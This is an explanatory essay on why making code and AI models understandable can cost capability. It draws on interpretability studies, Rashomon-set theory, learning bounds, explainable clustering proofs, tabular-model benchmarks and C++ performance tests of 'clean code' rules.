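# Why making code and AI models understandable can conflict with making them capable

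## What understandability and capability mean, and how systems are built for each

People want computer systems to be both understandable and capable, but getting more of one can mean accepting less of the other. In ordinary source code, a programmer may make a routine faster but harder to read. The same conflict occurs inside trained AI models and in the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. People disagree about whether the conflict is fundamental or only results from how they build these systems today.

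A program is a list of instructions, usually written by a person, that a computer carries out exactly. A neural network also runs on a computer, but its behaviour comes from a very large collection of numbers called weights, which set how strongly its basic units, called neurons, affect one another. Each neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number. People don't choose the weights by hand. Instead, a training procedure repeatedly runs the network on examples, computes the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A language model predicts the next word or piece of a word, and its loss is low when it gave a high probability to the one that actually came next.

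People write a program directly, but for a neural network they write only the procedure that produces it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of AI models, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. Having access to every weight doesn't close the gap. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and that most neurons seem to do several distinct jobs.

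### Understandable to whom, and for what

Understandability is how readily and accurately a person can work out what a system does and why. (For the inner workings of a trained network, the usual word is interpretability.) *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats understandability as a matter of both the model and its human audience. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) draws the practical conclusion, as its title suggests, that asking whether a system is interpretable also requires specifying to whom.

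Understandability also depends on the purpose. Someone may want to predict what a system will do, check whether a particular output is right, or repair the system when it breaks, and a system can be good for one of these and bad for another. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The only differences were whether the model used two features of the apartment or eight, and whether people could see its formula. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But the model priced two test apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms much too high, and people who could see the formula corrected these mistakes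 less often than people who couldn't.

The likely reason is overload, since the difference nearly disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the odd apartments. The participants were laypeople looking at a formula with at most eight terms, so the result doesn't carry over directly to engineers looking at a network. But it does show that a display can help people with prediction while making them worse at checking.

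Capability is easier to define than understandability. It is how well a system does its task within a given budget, which may be computing time, memory, number of weights or hours of human work. It is measured by speed for code and by accuracy or loss for a model. Comparisons that leave out the budget are nearly meaningless, since a bigger budget will often improve the score whatever else changes.

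### Design and search

Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* (2020) traces the difficulty of understanding well-performing systems to the way people make them. In design, an engineer starts from materials with known properties and builds up, alternating between construction, which means getting something to run, and factorization, which means rearranging it into parts that each have a short description. Flint calls such a description a story and says it should be both simple and accurate. A story is accurate if a person who acts as though the system were as simple as the story won't be harmed or surprised. For example, a programmer can use a database by thinking of rows and tables, without knowing which bits sit where in memory.

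Flint calls a part together with its story an abstraction layer. A *comprehensible artifact* is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, with only a limited amount of glue between the parts and the whole. The recursion is the key requirement. A network that tells cats from dogs has a good story on the outside (put a picture in, get a label out), so it counts as an abstraction layer. But it isn't a comprehensible artifact, because nobody knows how to break it into crisp parts and then break those down in turn, as a mechanic can with a car.

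In search, by contrast, the engineer writes down an objective and sets up a process that tries many candidates and keeps whichever scores best. Training a neural network is the main modern example. Flint describes search as construction without factorization, meaning that the stories are never written because the process doesn't need them.

Search can also produce programs rather than networks. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) framed the search for a better sorting routine as a single-player game and trained an AI system to play it. The system found new sorting routines. How readable the result of a search is depends partly on what kind of thing is being searched for.

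Sorting is also Flint's own example. Suppose someone needs to put lists of integers in order, has never studied the subject, and knows that a single wrong answer will kill people. One option is to write a program from scratch. A beginner might write one that repeatedly moves the smallest remaining number to the end of the output until none are left. It's slow, but a reader can quickly see why it must work for a list of any length. The other option is to train a network. Training conditions are nearly ideal, since examples are unlimited and every correct answer is known. But even if the network passes every test, those tests only include lists up to some length and integers up to some size. Before trusting the network beyond those limits, Flint would want to examine its internals and work out, piece by piece, what procedure it follows.

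Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) have since run a very close version of this thought experiment in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained many copies of a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to sort lists of 16 different integers. Each copy had two attention layers, which let the computation at one position in the text draw on other positions. The copies differed only in their random starting weights, and they reached perfect accuracy. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some copies still sorted correctly and others fell to roughly zero accuracy, because the two groups had learned different algorithms.

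Scores on 16-number lists had not shown which copies used both layers and which used only one. Copies that used both sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, while copies that used one failed on those lists and on shuffled runs of consecutive integers, even short ones. Such runs are rare in random lists of 16, but longer lists have more closely packed numbers, which explains both failures. When the two layers started on equal terms, only 26% of copies learned the version that works on longer lists.

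This is good evidence for Flint's worry. Testing on longer lists would have exposed the bad copies without looking inside them. The case of consecutive integers is harder to dismiss, because a tester has to suspect that sort of input before trying it, and knowing how the network works helps a tester decide what to suspect.

### Why search might drift away from what people can follow

Flint also gives a general reason to expect that training won't produce understandable networks. Nearly all possible valid Python programs are spaghetti code, and a reader would have to go through a vast number to find one that a software company would accept in code review. Similarly, the networks with a clean internal structure presumably occupy a tiny region of all possible weight settings. Training adjusts the weights only to lower the loss, so even if it started inside that region, each step would very probably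 lead out of it unless someone was explicitly working to keep it there.

The argument depends on the claims that understandable solutions are rare and that training does not favour them. Hardly anyone would dispute the first claim. The second is less certain than it looks, because a score that doesn't measure understandability can still favour it by accident if whatever makes a solution score well also tends to make it easier to understand.

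There is some evidence that this happens. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) describes how a one-layer transformer learned to sort lists of ten numbers. Its two attention heads, units that work side by side within a layer, at first handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Later in training they divided the range between them, and a measure of the solution's complexity fell. It still fell without weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights and that many people credit with producing simpler solutions.

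*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) turns trained transformers into programs. RASP is a small programming language whose operations mirror what a transformer computes. The method rewrites the whole network in a version of RASP, then deletes every line that makes no real difference. It succeeds if the short program still matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. For one network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the method cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. The program for sorting is also short. It looks up the numbers larger than the current one, favours the smallest of them and outputs it. For eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers had networks that worked on longer inputs than those in training, and all of these could be turned into short programs. Networks that didn't work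 on longer inputs were hard to convert.

So search sometimes finds solutions that a person can read, even when readability wasn't a goal. It is unclear how far this generalizes. These are tiny networks trained on textbook problems, and Huang and colleagues selected the network that did best on longer inputs for each task. They think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program. The sorting results are also hard to reconcile. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted uses a single attention step and works on longer lists, while the single-layer solutions that Gatmiry and colleagues found do not work on longer lists. Any of several differences between the set-ups might explain this, including that one kept information about position in the list and the other removed it.

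Flint's argument still seems to support the weaker claim that nothing in ordinary training guarantees an understandable result. Gatmiry and colleagues could push every copy into one algorithm or the other by changing the typical size of one layer's starting weights from 0.010 to 0.013 or less. If such a small change can determine which algorithm a network learns, it would be rash to count on getting the readable one.

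### Short is not the same as easy

A natural fix is to add simplicity to the score. The standard abstract measure of simplicity is description length, the number of symbols it takes to specify something. Flint considers this a weak proxy for what people find easy. Most people reason effortlessly about tangled social situations that take a great many words to specify, yet they need real training to grasp the definition of a ring in abstract algebra, which fits in a few lines. People understand new things through things they already know.

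Flint's alternative is to measure the shortest description of the system in terms of concepts that a particular person already has, treating those concepts as primitives that add nothing to the length. This is best read as meaning that *defining* a familiar concept adds nothing, while each *use* of it still adds a word. Otherwise, any description in familiar terms would have zero length. If *C* is the set of concepts a reader has, the quantity is *L*(*S* | *C*), the length of the shortest accurate description of system *S* for someone who can use anything in *C* without explaining it. Readers with different backgrounds will, and should, get different values for the same system.

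Variable names suggest that shorter code isn't always easier to understand. *On the Structure and Semantics of Identifier Names* (2025) reports an experiment by Hofmeister and colleagues in which programmers understood code 19% faster on average when its names were full words than when they were abbreviations or single letters. The full words were easier because readers already knew them. However, *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) notes several studies in which abbreviations had no significant effect. It also cites a finding that some names are worse than consecutive letters of the alphabet because they lead readers into errors, which fits Flint's demand that a story be accurate as well as simple.

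If understandability depends on the reader's concepts, it can improve when the reader learns new ones, even if the system doesn't change. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need new words for concepts that machines have and humans lack. Its best example comes from chess, where researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. The result is encouraging, although such strong players are not typical readers. Nobody has a list of what is in *C*, which makes it hard to put *L*(*S* | *C*) into a training score.

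### The frontier

A graph of every system that someone could build on a given budget, with capability on one axis and understandability on the other, shows how the two conflict. Some of these systems are bad choices because another system is better on both measures. The rest form the frontier, the set of best available combinations, where more of one means less of the other.

Suppose a team can afford either model A, which is right 95% of the time and whose answers a reader can predict 60% of the time, or model B, with 90% and 80%. Choosing B over A lowers accuracy by five points. A third model with 88% and 70% is off the frontier, since B is better in both respects. If the budget doubles, the team can build model D, which has A's accuracy (95%) and B's predictability (80%). The same money could instead buy model E, with 97% and 60%, so a team that insists on 80% predictability still gives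 up two points of accuracy.

Requiring a system to be understandable can reduce how capable it is at a fixed budget. The size of that loss is a separate question from whether a larger budget or a better method would allow more capability at every level of understandability. If an engineer compares a large readable model with a small opaque one and finds the readable one no less capable, the result shows that a larger budget can offset any loss, but it doesn't measure the loss at a fixed budget.

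Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, plotted a frontier of this kind for language models trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. They measured capability by loss and interpretability by the number of connections in a circuit, averaged over 20 simple tasks. A circuit is the small part of a network that carries out one behaviour. They call the number of connections only a proxy for interpretability. Setting more weights to zero in a model of the same total size made the circuits smaller and the loss worse, which is movement along the frontier. Making the model larger improved the frontier itself.

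At a fixed budget, making a system understandable may not always make it less capable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds that for most problems an interpretable model can match an opaque one, or nearly so. For some tasks, though, people can't design a system by hand even if they accept less capability. When Flint was writing, nobody knew how to design a program by hand that tells cats from dogs. Flint proposes automating design so that it gains from more computing power, as search does. This could allow better combinations of understandability and capability, but Flint says nobody yet knows how to do it.

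## When a demand for understandability must lower performance

Anyone who insists on an understandable system has to choose from a smaller set. Let *F* be every system that a team could build on its budget, and let *U* be the ones among them that its readers would accept as understandable. The best system in *U* is also in *F*, so it can't beat the best in *F*. Writing *V*(*f*) for the capability of a system *f*:

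max *V*(*f*) over *U* ≤ max *V*(*f*) over *F*

The performance lost to the demand is the right side minus the left. This loss is zero if some best system is understandable, and positive if none is. A stricter demand makes *U* smaller, so the loss either stays the same or rises.

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) start from this inequality to study classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that somebody has decided which models count as interpretable without looking at the training data. The inequality holds for any such choice, including linear formulas, small decision trees, or image models that base their answers on parts of the picture that people find sensible.

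Requiring a model to be understandable can lower its performance without making the decision difficult. In *Shaking up the dogma*, the philosophers Grote and Buchholz hold that a real trade-off needs two aims that nobody can fully meet together, and also a hard choice, in which each option is better in some relevant way. They argue that choosing between accuracy and interpretability can stop being hard once people have settled what the model is for and where they will use it.

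The inequality does not determine the size of the gap between the best system in *F* and the best understandable one, and a team with limited data and an imperfect search may find neither. A team can therefore demand understandability and lose little or no performance in three situations. First, *F* may contain so many near-best systems that some of them are understandable, which makes the gap close to zero. Second, data may be scarce, so that a team choosing from all of *F* ends up with a model that fits noise in its sample. Third, the search may be too weak to find the best system in *F*, and the restriction may lead it to a better system than it would otherwise find. In the last two situations, the understandable system can perform better than the one the team would have chosen from all of *F*, even if the gap is large.

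### Many near-best models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of past arrests. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that US courts have used to predict whether someone will be arrested again. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and false alarms.

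That result is striking, but it's weak evidence about how much requiring an understandable model lowers performance. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so three rules that match it may still do worse than the best opaque model trained on the same data. A better example is a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on those data.

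Her explanation for such results draws on the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) formalized the idea in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. For a tolerance *θ*, the Rashomon set contains every model in *F* whose training loss is at most *θ* above the lowest training loss in *F*. The Rashomon ratio is the share of *F* in this set. She argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

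Suppose *F* holds 100,000 models, 1% of them are good enough, and someone draws models at random to represent the understandable ones. Semenova and colleagues calculate that 526 draws are enough for a guarantee of near-best accuracy to hold with 99% probability. This is because, on average, about five of the 526 will be good, and the chance that none will be is only about 0.5%. If just 0.1% of the models are good, the same guarantee requires 5,156 draws.

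So the argument can still hold if readable solutions are rare, since 526 out of 100,000 is already rare, but only if they are scattered fairly evenly among the good and the bad. Semenova and colleagues admit that nobody picks simple models at random and that the example is artificial. They think it's still informative because of approximation theory, which studies how closely simple functions can follow complicated ones. If every complicated model has a simple one close by, and if a small change in a model changes its loss only a little, then a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. A close simple model is plausible when the task is to predict loan defaults from twenty columns, where a curve with a few steps can follow a smooth one closely. It's much less plausible for telling cats from dogs, since nobody knows a short rule that comes close to what a good network does.

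*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) traces large Rashomon sets to randomness in the outcomes. Two people with identical records may behave differently, and no model can predict the difference. This noise makes complicated models do worse on new cases, which leads people to use simpler classes of model, where a larger share of the models is good. In tests on 19 datasets, this share, called the Rashomon ratio, fell as the researchers allowed deeper decision trees or more complex linear models.

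Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits her claim according to how noisy a problem is. Image recognition has almost no noise in her sense, because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. She says the same of language, and says that enormously complex networks dominate both fields. She thinks such networks have made no progress on noisy problems and can't.

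Language fits this division badly. Many different words can follow the same text, so the next word is random given the input, yet large networks predict it far better than any simple model does. Noise alone therefore doesn't ensure that a simple model can match a complex one. Rudin also requires that the simple models be able to represent the complex ones well enough. That condition presumably fails in language, and it is harder to check in advance than noise is.

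### Scarce data

Dziugaite and colleagues split the error of a trained model into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Estimation error is the extra error from picking a worse model because the training sample was misleading. Restricting the class to interpretable models can only raise the approximation error or leave it unchanged, but it often lowers the estimation error. The restriction increases total error if approximation error rises by more than estimation error falls, and reduces it if the rise is smaller.

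A standard bound gives a feel for the sizes. For one fixed model, the chance that its true error exceeds its error on *n* random training examples by more than *t* is at most e^(−2*nt*²). A learner picks from a class *H* of many models, any of which might have been lucky on the sample, so the chance that at least one of them is off by more than *t* is at most |*H*| times as large, where |*H*| is the number of models. Setting |*H*| · e^(−2*nt*²) equal to a small probability *d* and solving for *t* gives

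*t* = √((ln|*H*| + ln(1/*d*)) / (2*n*))

With probability at least 1 − *d*, no model in the class has a true error more than *t* above its training error. For *d* = 0.05, and for classes that take 1,000 or 20 yes-or-no choices to specify a model, the values of *t* are:

| Models in the class | 1,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.59 | 0.019 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 0.09 | 0.003 |

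Suppose the best fit from the large class gets 10% of the training examples wrong and the best from the small class gets 15% wrong. At 1,000 examples, the bound guarantees an error of at most 69% for the large class and 24% for the small one. At 1,000,000 examples, the guarantees are 11.9% and 15.3%, so the large class has the better one. The two guarantees are equal at about 100,000 examples. The small class loses its advantage because *t* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* in both classes. The difference in *t* between the classes therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.016, while the difference in training error stays at 0.05.

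These figures are upper bounds on error, and they can be very loose because they must hold for every possible source of data and for the worst-case model in the class. A guarantee of at most 69% error is useless for a choice between two answers, where random guessing gives 50%. A network with a million 16-bit weights belongs to a class of up to 2^16,000,000 models. For a million examples, the formula gives that class a bound of more than 2, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Yet networks of that size often predict new cases well. The formula is therefore a poor guide to where the crossing point lies in practice, though it is a good guide to which way more data move the result.

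The bound also doesn't depend on whether people can understand the programs. A class of 2²⁰ tangled programs has the same bound as a class of 2²⁰ neat ones. Having few candidates helps when data are scarce, so an understandable class helps only insofar as it is small.

Dziugaite and colleagues go through the cases in terms of a class's capacity, a measure of how many different patterns it can fit, which replaces ln|*H*| when a class is infinite. If the training examples far outnumber the capacity of the full class, estimation error is small with or without the restriction, so the result depends on approximation error alone. Requiring interpretability then lowers accuracy if the interpretable models fit the world worse, and otherwise makes no noticeable difference. With a moderate amount of data, the restriction may lower estimation error a lot, and the interpretable model may be as accurate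 as the unrestricted one or more so. The restriction may also not help, because a class that seems huge can have a small capacity for the data that actually occur.

Requiring understandability can also lower performance when the best model in the full class makes almost no errors. Estimation error can then shrink in proportion to *C*/*n*, where *C* is the capacity and *n* is the number of training examples, rather than √(*C*/*n*). If the interpretable models can't get close to zero error, their estimation error shrinks at the slower rate. Leaving out constants, with 10,000 examples a class of capacity 100 at the fast rate has an estimation error of 100/10,000 = 0.01, while a class of capacity 10 at the slow rate has √(10/10,000), or about 0.03. The smaller class would then have more of both kinds of error. This is one more reason to expect interpretable models to perform worse in tasks such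 as image recognition, where near-perfect accuracy is possible.

### Imperfect search

Training doesn't reliably find the best model in a class, so a restriction can change which model it finds. The restriction can help if it builds in structure that the task has. For example, in the small sorting networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained, ruling out the method that fails on longer lists would have improved performance a lot on long lists without reducing it on short ones.

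Readable models can also help people improve the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy data that included cable records from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when her team read the models, found mistakes in the data and false assumptions, and trained again. In the end, the most accurate models were simple ones. Comparisons on a fixed dataset miss this effect, so they may understate the value of readable models.

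But a restriction can also make the search harder. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a formula made of three lists of conditions, which answers yes if everything on at least one list is true. A lender might approve anyone who has a job and no defaults, or who owns a house and has savings, or who has a guarantor with a job. People can read such a rule easily. However, unless RP = NP, which hardly any computer scientist believes, no algorithm can learn rules of this form and write them in the same form in time that grows only polynomially with the number of conditions.

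The same rules become easy to learn if the learner may write them in a different form. Any such rule is equivalent to a long list of requirements, each met when at least one of three conditions holds. With *n* yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are (2*n*)³ possible requirements, so for 20 facts there are 64,000. A simple algorithm can find the right ones, though it may need more examples, and the resulting list may be far too long to follow. The accuracy lost to readability, as defined above, is zero here because the readable rule is exactly as accurate as the unreadable one, but the readable rule is hard to find.

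This matters in practice because a search for a small model is usually hard. Rudin writes the goal for rule lists and decision trees as minimizing

(share of training examples the model gets wrong) + *λ* × (size of the model)

where *λ* sets how much accuracy to give up for brevity. If *λ* = 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. In general, minimizing this is computationally hard. Specialized methods can still do it in some cases, and CORELS found the provably best rule list for the Florida data in under a minute. Finding the whole set of near-best small trees remains much more demanding. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, report that exact methods need immense memory and time, and offer an approximation that recovers almost all of the set with far less of both.

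A weak search among understandable models can also make the loss in performance look bigger than it is. Comparing a badly optimized simple model with a well-tuned opaque one measures the effect of the weak search as well as the effect of the restriction. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but he was thinking of trees from CART, a 1984 algorithm that chooses its questions one at a time and never optimizes the tree as a whole. Rudin fairly objects that the B belongs to CART and not to decision trees in general.

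### A price that mathematicians have proved

Clustering is one of the few tasks where researchers have proven how much performance an understandable answer must lose. The aim is to divide data points into *k* groups, each with a centre, so that points lie close to their centres. *k*-medians minimizes the total distance from the points to their centres, where each distance is the sum of the differences in each feature. *k*-means minimizes the total of the squared straight-line distances. The best groups often have slanted borders, so membership might depend on a weighted sum of all the features, such as age, weight and height.

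Working with colleagues, Dasgupta (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, proposed to use only groups that a small decision tree can define. Each question in the tree compares one feature with one threshold, such as whether a person weighs more than 70 kg, and each of the *k* end points is one group. A tree for ten groups has nine questions, so it uses at most nine features even if the data have thousands. The price of explainability is the cost of the best such clustering divided by the cost of the best clustering of any kind, in the worst case over all datasets. (It is a ratio, so a price of 1 means no loss.)

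Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* that for *k*-medians this price is at most 1 + *H*ₖ₋₁, where *H*ₖ₋₁ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*k* − 1). For *k* = 10, the price is at most about 3.83, so if someone can divide a dataset into ten groups at a cost of 100, some tree can do it for 383 or less.

A very simple method achieves this on average. It starts from a good unrestricted clustering and makes random cuts, each on one feature, until every centre is in its own region. An example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a point is at distance 1 from its own centre, and the other *k* − 1 centres are much further away at distance *D*, each in a different direction. A random cut is more likely to hit a long gap than a short one. While *m* of the far centres are still in the point's region, the chance that the next cut separates the point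 from its own centre is about 1/(*mD*). Adding these chances as *m* falls from *k* − 1 to 1 gives about *H*ₖ₋₁/*D*. A separated point ends up at distance *D*, so the expected extra distance is about *H*ₖ₋₁, on top of the original 1. The hard part of the proof is showing that no other arrangement is worse.

No other method can do much better in the worst case. Gupta and colleagues also proved that when *k* is large, some datasets force every tree to have a total distance from points to their centres at least about ln *k* times the optimum. (This bound describes growing *k*, so it gives no figure for *k* = 10.) An older construction shows why. It places each centre at a random corner of a *d*-dimensional cube and surrounds it with *d* points, each differing from it in one feature. The best clustering has a total distance of *dk*. Any question about a feature separates each centre still in that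 branch from the one point that differs from it in that feature, and that point ends up with a centre about *d*/2 away. A tree needs at least log₂ *k* levels of questions, so its total distance is about (*dk*/2) log₂ *k*. With 1,024 groups, that is about five times the total for the best clustering.

For *k*-means, requiring understandable clusters can worsen the result by a far larger factor. This factor grows at least in proportion to *k* and at most in proportion to *k* ln ln *k*, and *SpEx* (2025), a later paper on methods for the same problem, still gives this as the best known range. These bounds leave the constants unspecified, so they can't be used to calculate the factor for ten groups.

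More computing power can't remove this gap, because it is between the best possible tree and the best possible clustering. The gap is a worst case, though, and Gupta and colleagues note that practical datasets often do have good trees. But these trees can be hard to find. Gupta and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a tree whose cost is within a factor of about ½ ln *k* of the best tree's. An AI research agent described in *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) made some progress on the search by proving that the 1 + *H*ₖ₋₁ guarantee is achievable without random choices when *k* or the number of features is fixed.

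The loss in performance also depends on what counts as explainable. According to *SpEx*, a richer kind of tree can reproduce any *k*-means clustering exactly, with no loss, but the result is arguably harder to explain. In the terms used above, allowing such trees enlarges *U* until it includes a best system.

### Comparisons on real data

Nearly all the recent comparisons of simple and opaque models use data in tables, where each row is a person, loan or measurement and each column is a feature. They don't cover images, text or program code.

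*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods, only with each other, on 216 real tables of data. In the 137 tasks that required predicting a number, there was a clear ranking. The top two methods were explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each feature, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Using plain linear regression to represent interpretable models would therefore tend to overstate how much performance is lost by requiring interpretability. In the 79 yes-or-no tasks, no method was consistently ahead. The methods that did the most to keep models small took much longer to train, which the researchers call an "interpretability tax". They measured interpretability by structural proxies, such as the size of a tree, and didn't test whether anyone understood the models.

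*XNNTab* (2025) reports a less favourable result for simple models. It introduces a partly interpretable neural network for data in tables. The network beat the simple models on nearly all the datasets, although logistic regression, a linear method for yes-or-no questions, tied with it on one. It performed about as well as the opaque models on some datasets and slightly worse than the best of them on another. This suggests that choosing the simplest models causes a real loss of performance, while choosing the new network causes a small one. But the network's developers ran the comparison, and Billa and colleagues warn that such studies can unintentionally favour the new method.

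The claim that good methods all perform about the same on noisy tables also looks less secure than it did. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN, a network trained in advance on many artificial tables, with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and was long among the strongest methods for tables. Over 49 classification datasets, TabPFN scored 0.854 on average and XGBoost 0.828. Both are opaque, so the difference doesn't show that interpretability lowers performance. But an interpretable model that only matched XGBoost on those datasets would no longer match the best method.

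The same shift appears in credit risk, the subject of the FICO contest. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. Networks trained in advance on other tables did best on average, and their lead was largest when there were few examples, which is where a small class of models ought to have its greatest advantage. The likely explanation is that this training also narrows the choice of models, by favouring the kinds of pattern that tables tend to contain, without making the model any easier to read.

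## How much speed clearer code gives up

The performance lost to understandability is easier to measure in source code than in predictive models, because a programmer can write the same calculation in two ways, confirm that the answers match, and time both. Casey Muratori, who comes from video game development, did this in *"Clean" Code, Horrible Performance* (2023), on the website Computer Enhance.

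Muratori criticized "clean code", a set of widely taught rules that supporters say make programs easier to maintain. Many of the rules don't affect how a program runs, but he picked out five that do. The five are to prefer polymorphism to if/else and switch statements, keep code from relying on the internals of the objects it works with, write small functions, have each function do one thing, and avoid repetition. Polymorphism lets a program use one name, such as "area", for an operation that each kind of object carries out in its own way. Muratori mostly accepts the rule against repetition but objects to the other four.

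### Adding up areas

Muratori's example task is to add up the areas of a long list of shapes, each a square, rectangle, triangle or circle. He took it from clean-code teaching material so that nobody could accuse him of making up a bad example.

He began by following the rules. A general class declares that every shape has an area, and four specific classes each store their own measurements and contain their own formula. The loop goes through the list, calls each shape's area function and adds the result to a total. This took about 35 processor cycles per shape. (A cycle is one tick of the processor's clock, which ticks billions of times a second.)

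Next he broke only the rule about polymorphism. He gave every shape the same kind of record, with a width, a height and a label for the kind of shape. A switch statement used the label to choose one of four formulas. The time fell to 24 cycles per shape, making the code about 1.5 times as fast.

Then he broke the rule about internals too. With the four formulas next to each other, he noticed that they are all versions of a single one:

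area = *c* × width × height

Here *c* is 1 for squares and rectangles, ½ for triangles and π for circles, if a square's side and a circle's radius are each stored twice. A small lookup table of these four values replaces the switch statement. This version took 3.0 to 3.5 cycles per shape, making it at least ten times as fast as the class hierarchy. Muratori admits that the timings are rough, but the differences are too big for that to matter much.

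He also tried a slightly harder task, multiplying each area by 1/(1 + the number of corners). This adds a second function call per shape to the class hierarchy but only changes the numbers in the table, where the ½ for triangles becomes ½ × ¼ = 0.125. The switch version was nearly twice as fast as the class hierarchy, and the table version nearly 15 times as fast. A lightly optimized version using AVX, instructions that handle several numbers at once, was 20 to 25 times as fast.

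Muratori concludes that the rules do more damage as problems get more complex, which goes further than his test supports. The number of corners depends only on the kind of shape, so it fits into the table without extra work. If each triangle had its own density, for example, every version would have to do extra work for every shape, and the speed gap might not grow.

### Where the time goes

In C++, the language used in the test, an operation that each class can carry out in its own way is called a virtual function. *The true price of virtual functions in C++*, from Johnny's Software Lab, describes how a program finds the right version. Each object contains a pointer, which is the memory address of a table of its class's functions. The program follows the pointer, reads the function's address from a known place in the table, and jumps to that address. When the function only multiplies two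 or three numbers, finding it can take longer than running it.

The shapes can also take longer to load from memory. A triangle needs more memory than a circle, so the two can't share an array in which every slot has the same size. The array holds pointers to the shapes instead, and the shapes may be scattered through memory. Processors typically fetch memory in blocks of 64 bytes, so one fetch brings in several shapes if they are next to each other, while scattered shapes may each need a separate fetch.

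Virtual functions also limit the compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions. The compiler can usually copy the body of a short ordinary function into the loop that calls it and then simplify the result. It can't do this when the choice of function depends on which object is used at run time.

*Polymorphism and performance* separates these causes in another C++ test, which adds up the areas of a million shapes and changes one thing at a time:

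| Arrangement | Million shapes per second |
| --- | --- |
| Virtual calls, only squares, next to each other in memory | just under 300 |
| Virtual calls, only squares, scattered | 75 |
| Direct calls, only squares, scattered | 165 |
| Virtual calls, three kinds mixed, scattered | 50 |
| Variants, three kinds mixed | 160 |
| Variants, sorted by kind | over 600 |

Scattering the squares in memory cut the speed to a quarter, and mixing in triangles and circles reduced it by a further third. A variant is a slot big enough for the largest type on a fixed list, with a tag that records which type it holds. Storing the shapes as variants puts them next to each other again, much as in Muratori's second version.

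Sorting helps so much because a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early, then discards that work if the prediction was wrong. With the kinds of shape in random order, the processor got 21% of these predictions wrong when running the variant version. After sorting, it got 0.5% wrong. Fewer wrong predictions probably also explain part of the improvement from 24 cycles to about 3 in Muratori's test, since with a table lookup the processor doesn't have to predict which formula comes next.

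The sorted variants were about 12 times as fast as the mixed virtual calls, and the code is almost as easy to read, because each shape still has a separate class with its own area function and a plainly written formula. The main loss is flexibility. Adding a new kind of shape now means changing the list of types and recompiling the code that uses it, whereas with virtual functions another programmer can add a hexagon without changing the existing code.

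Some C++ programmers objected that Muratori should have tried templates. A template is a function that the programmer writes once and the compiler copies for each type, so the program can keep its neat structure without run-time calls. The last version in *Polymorphism and performance* supports them. It puts squares, circles and triangles in three separate arrays and adds up each array with a templated function, which was faster still. A variant takes 24 bytes, so a 64-byte block holds 2.67 variants, while the separate arrays fit 8 squares, 8 circles or 4 triangles into a block. A million evenly mixed shapes therefore need about 167,000 blocks instead of 375,000.

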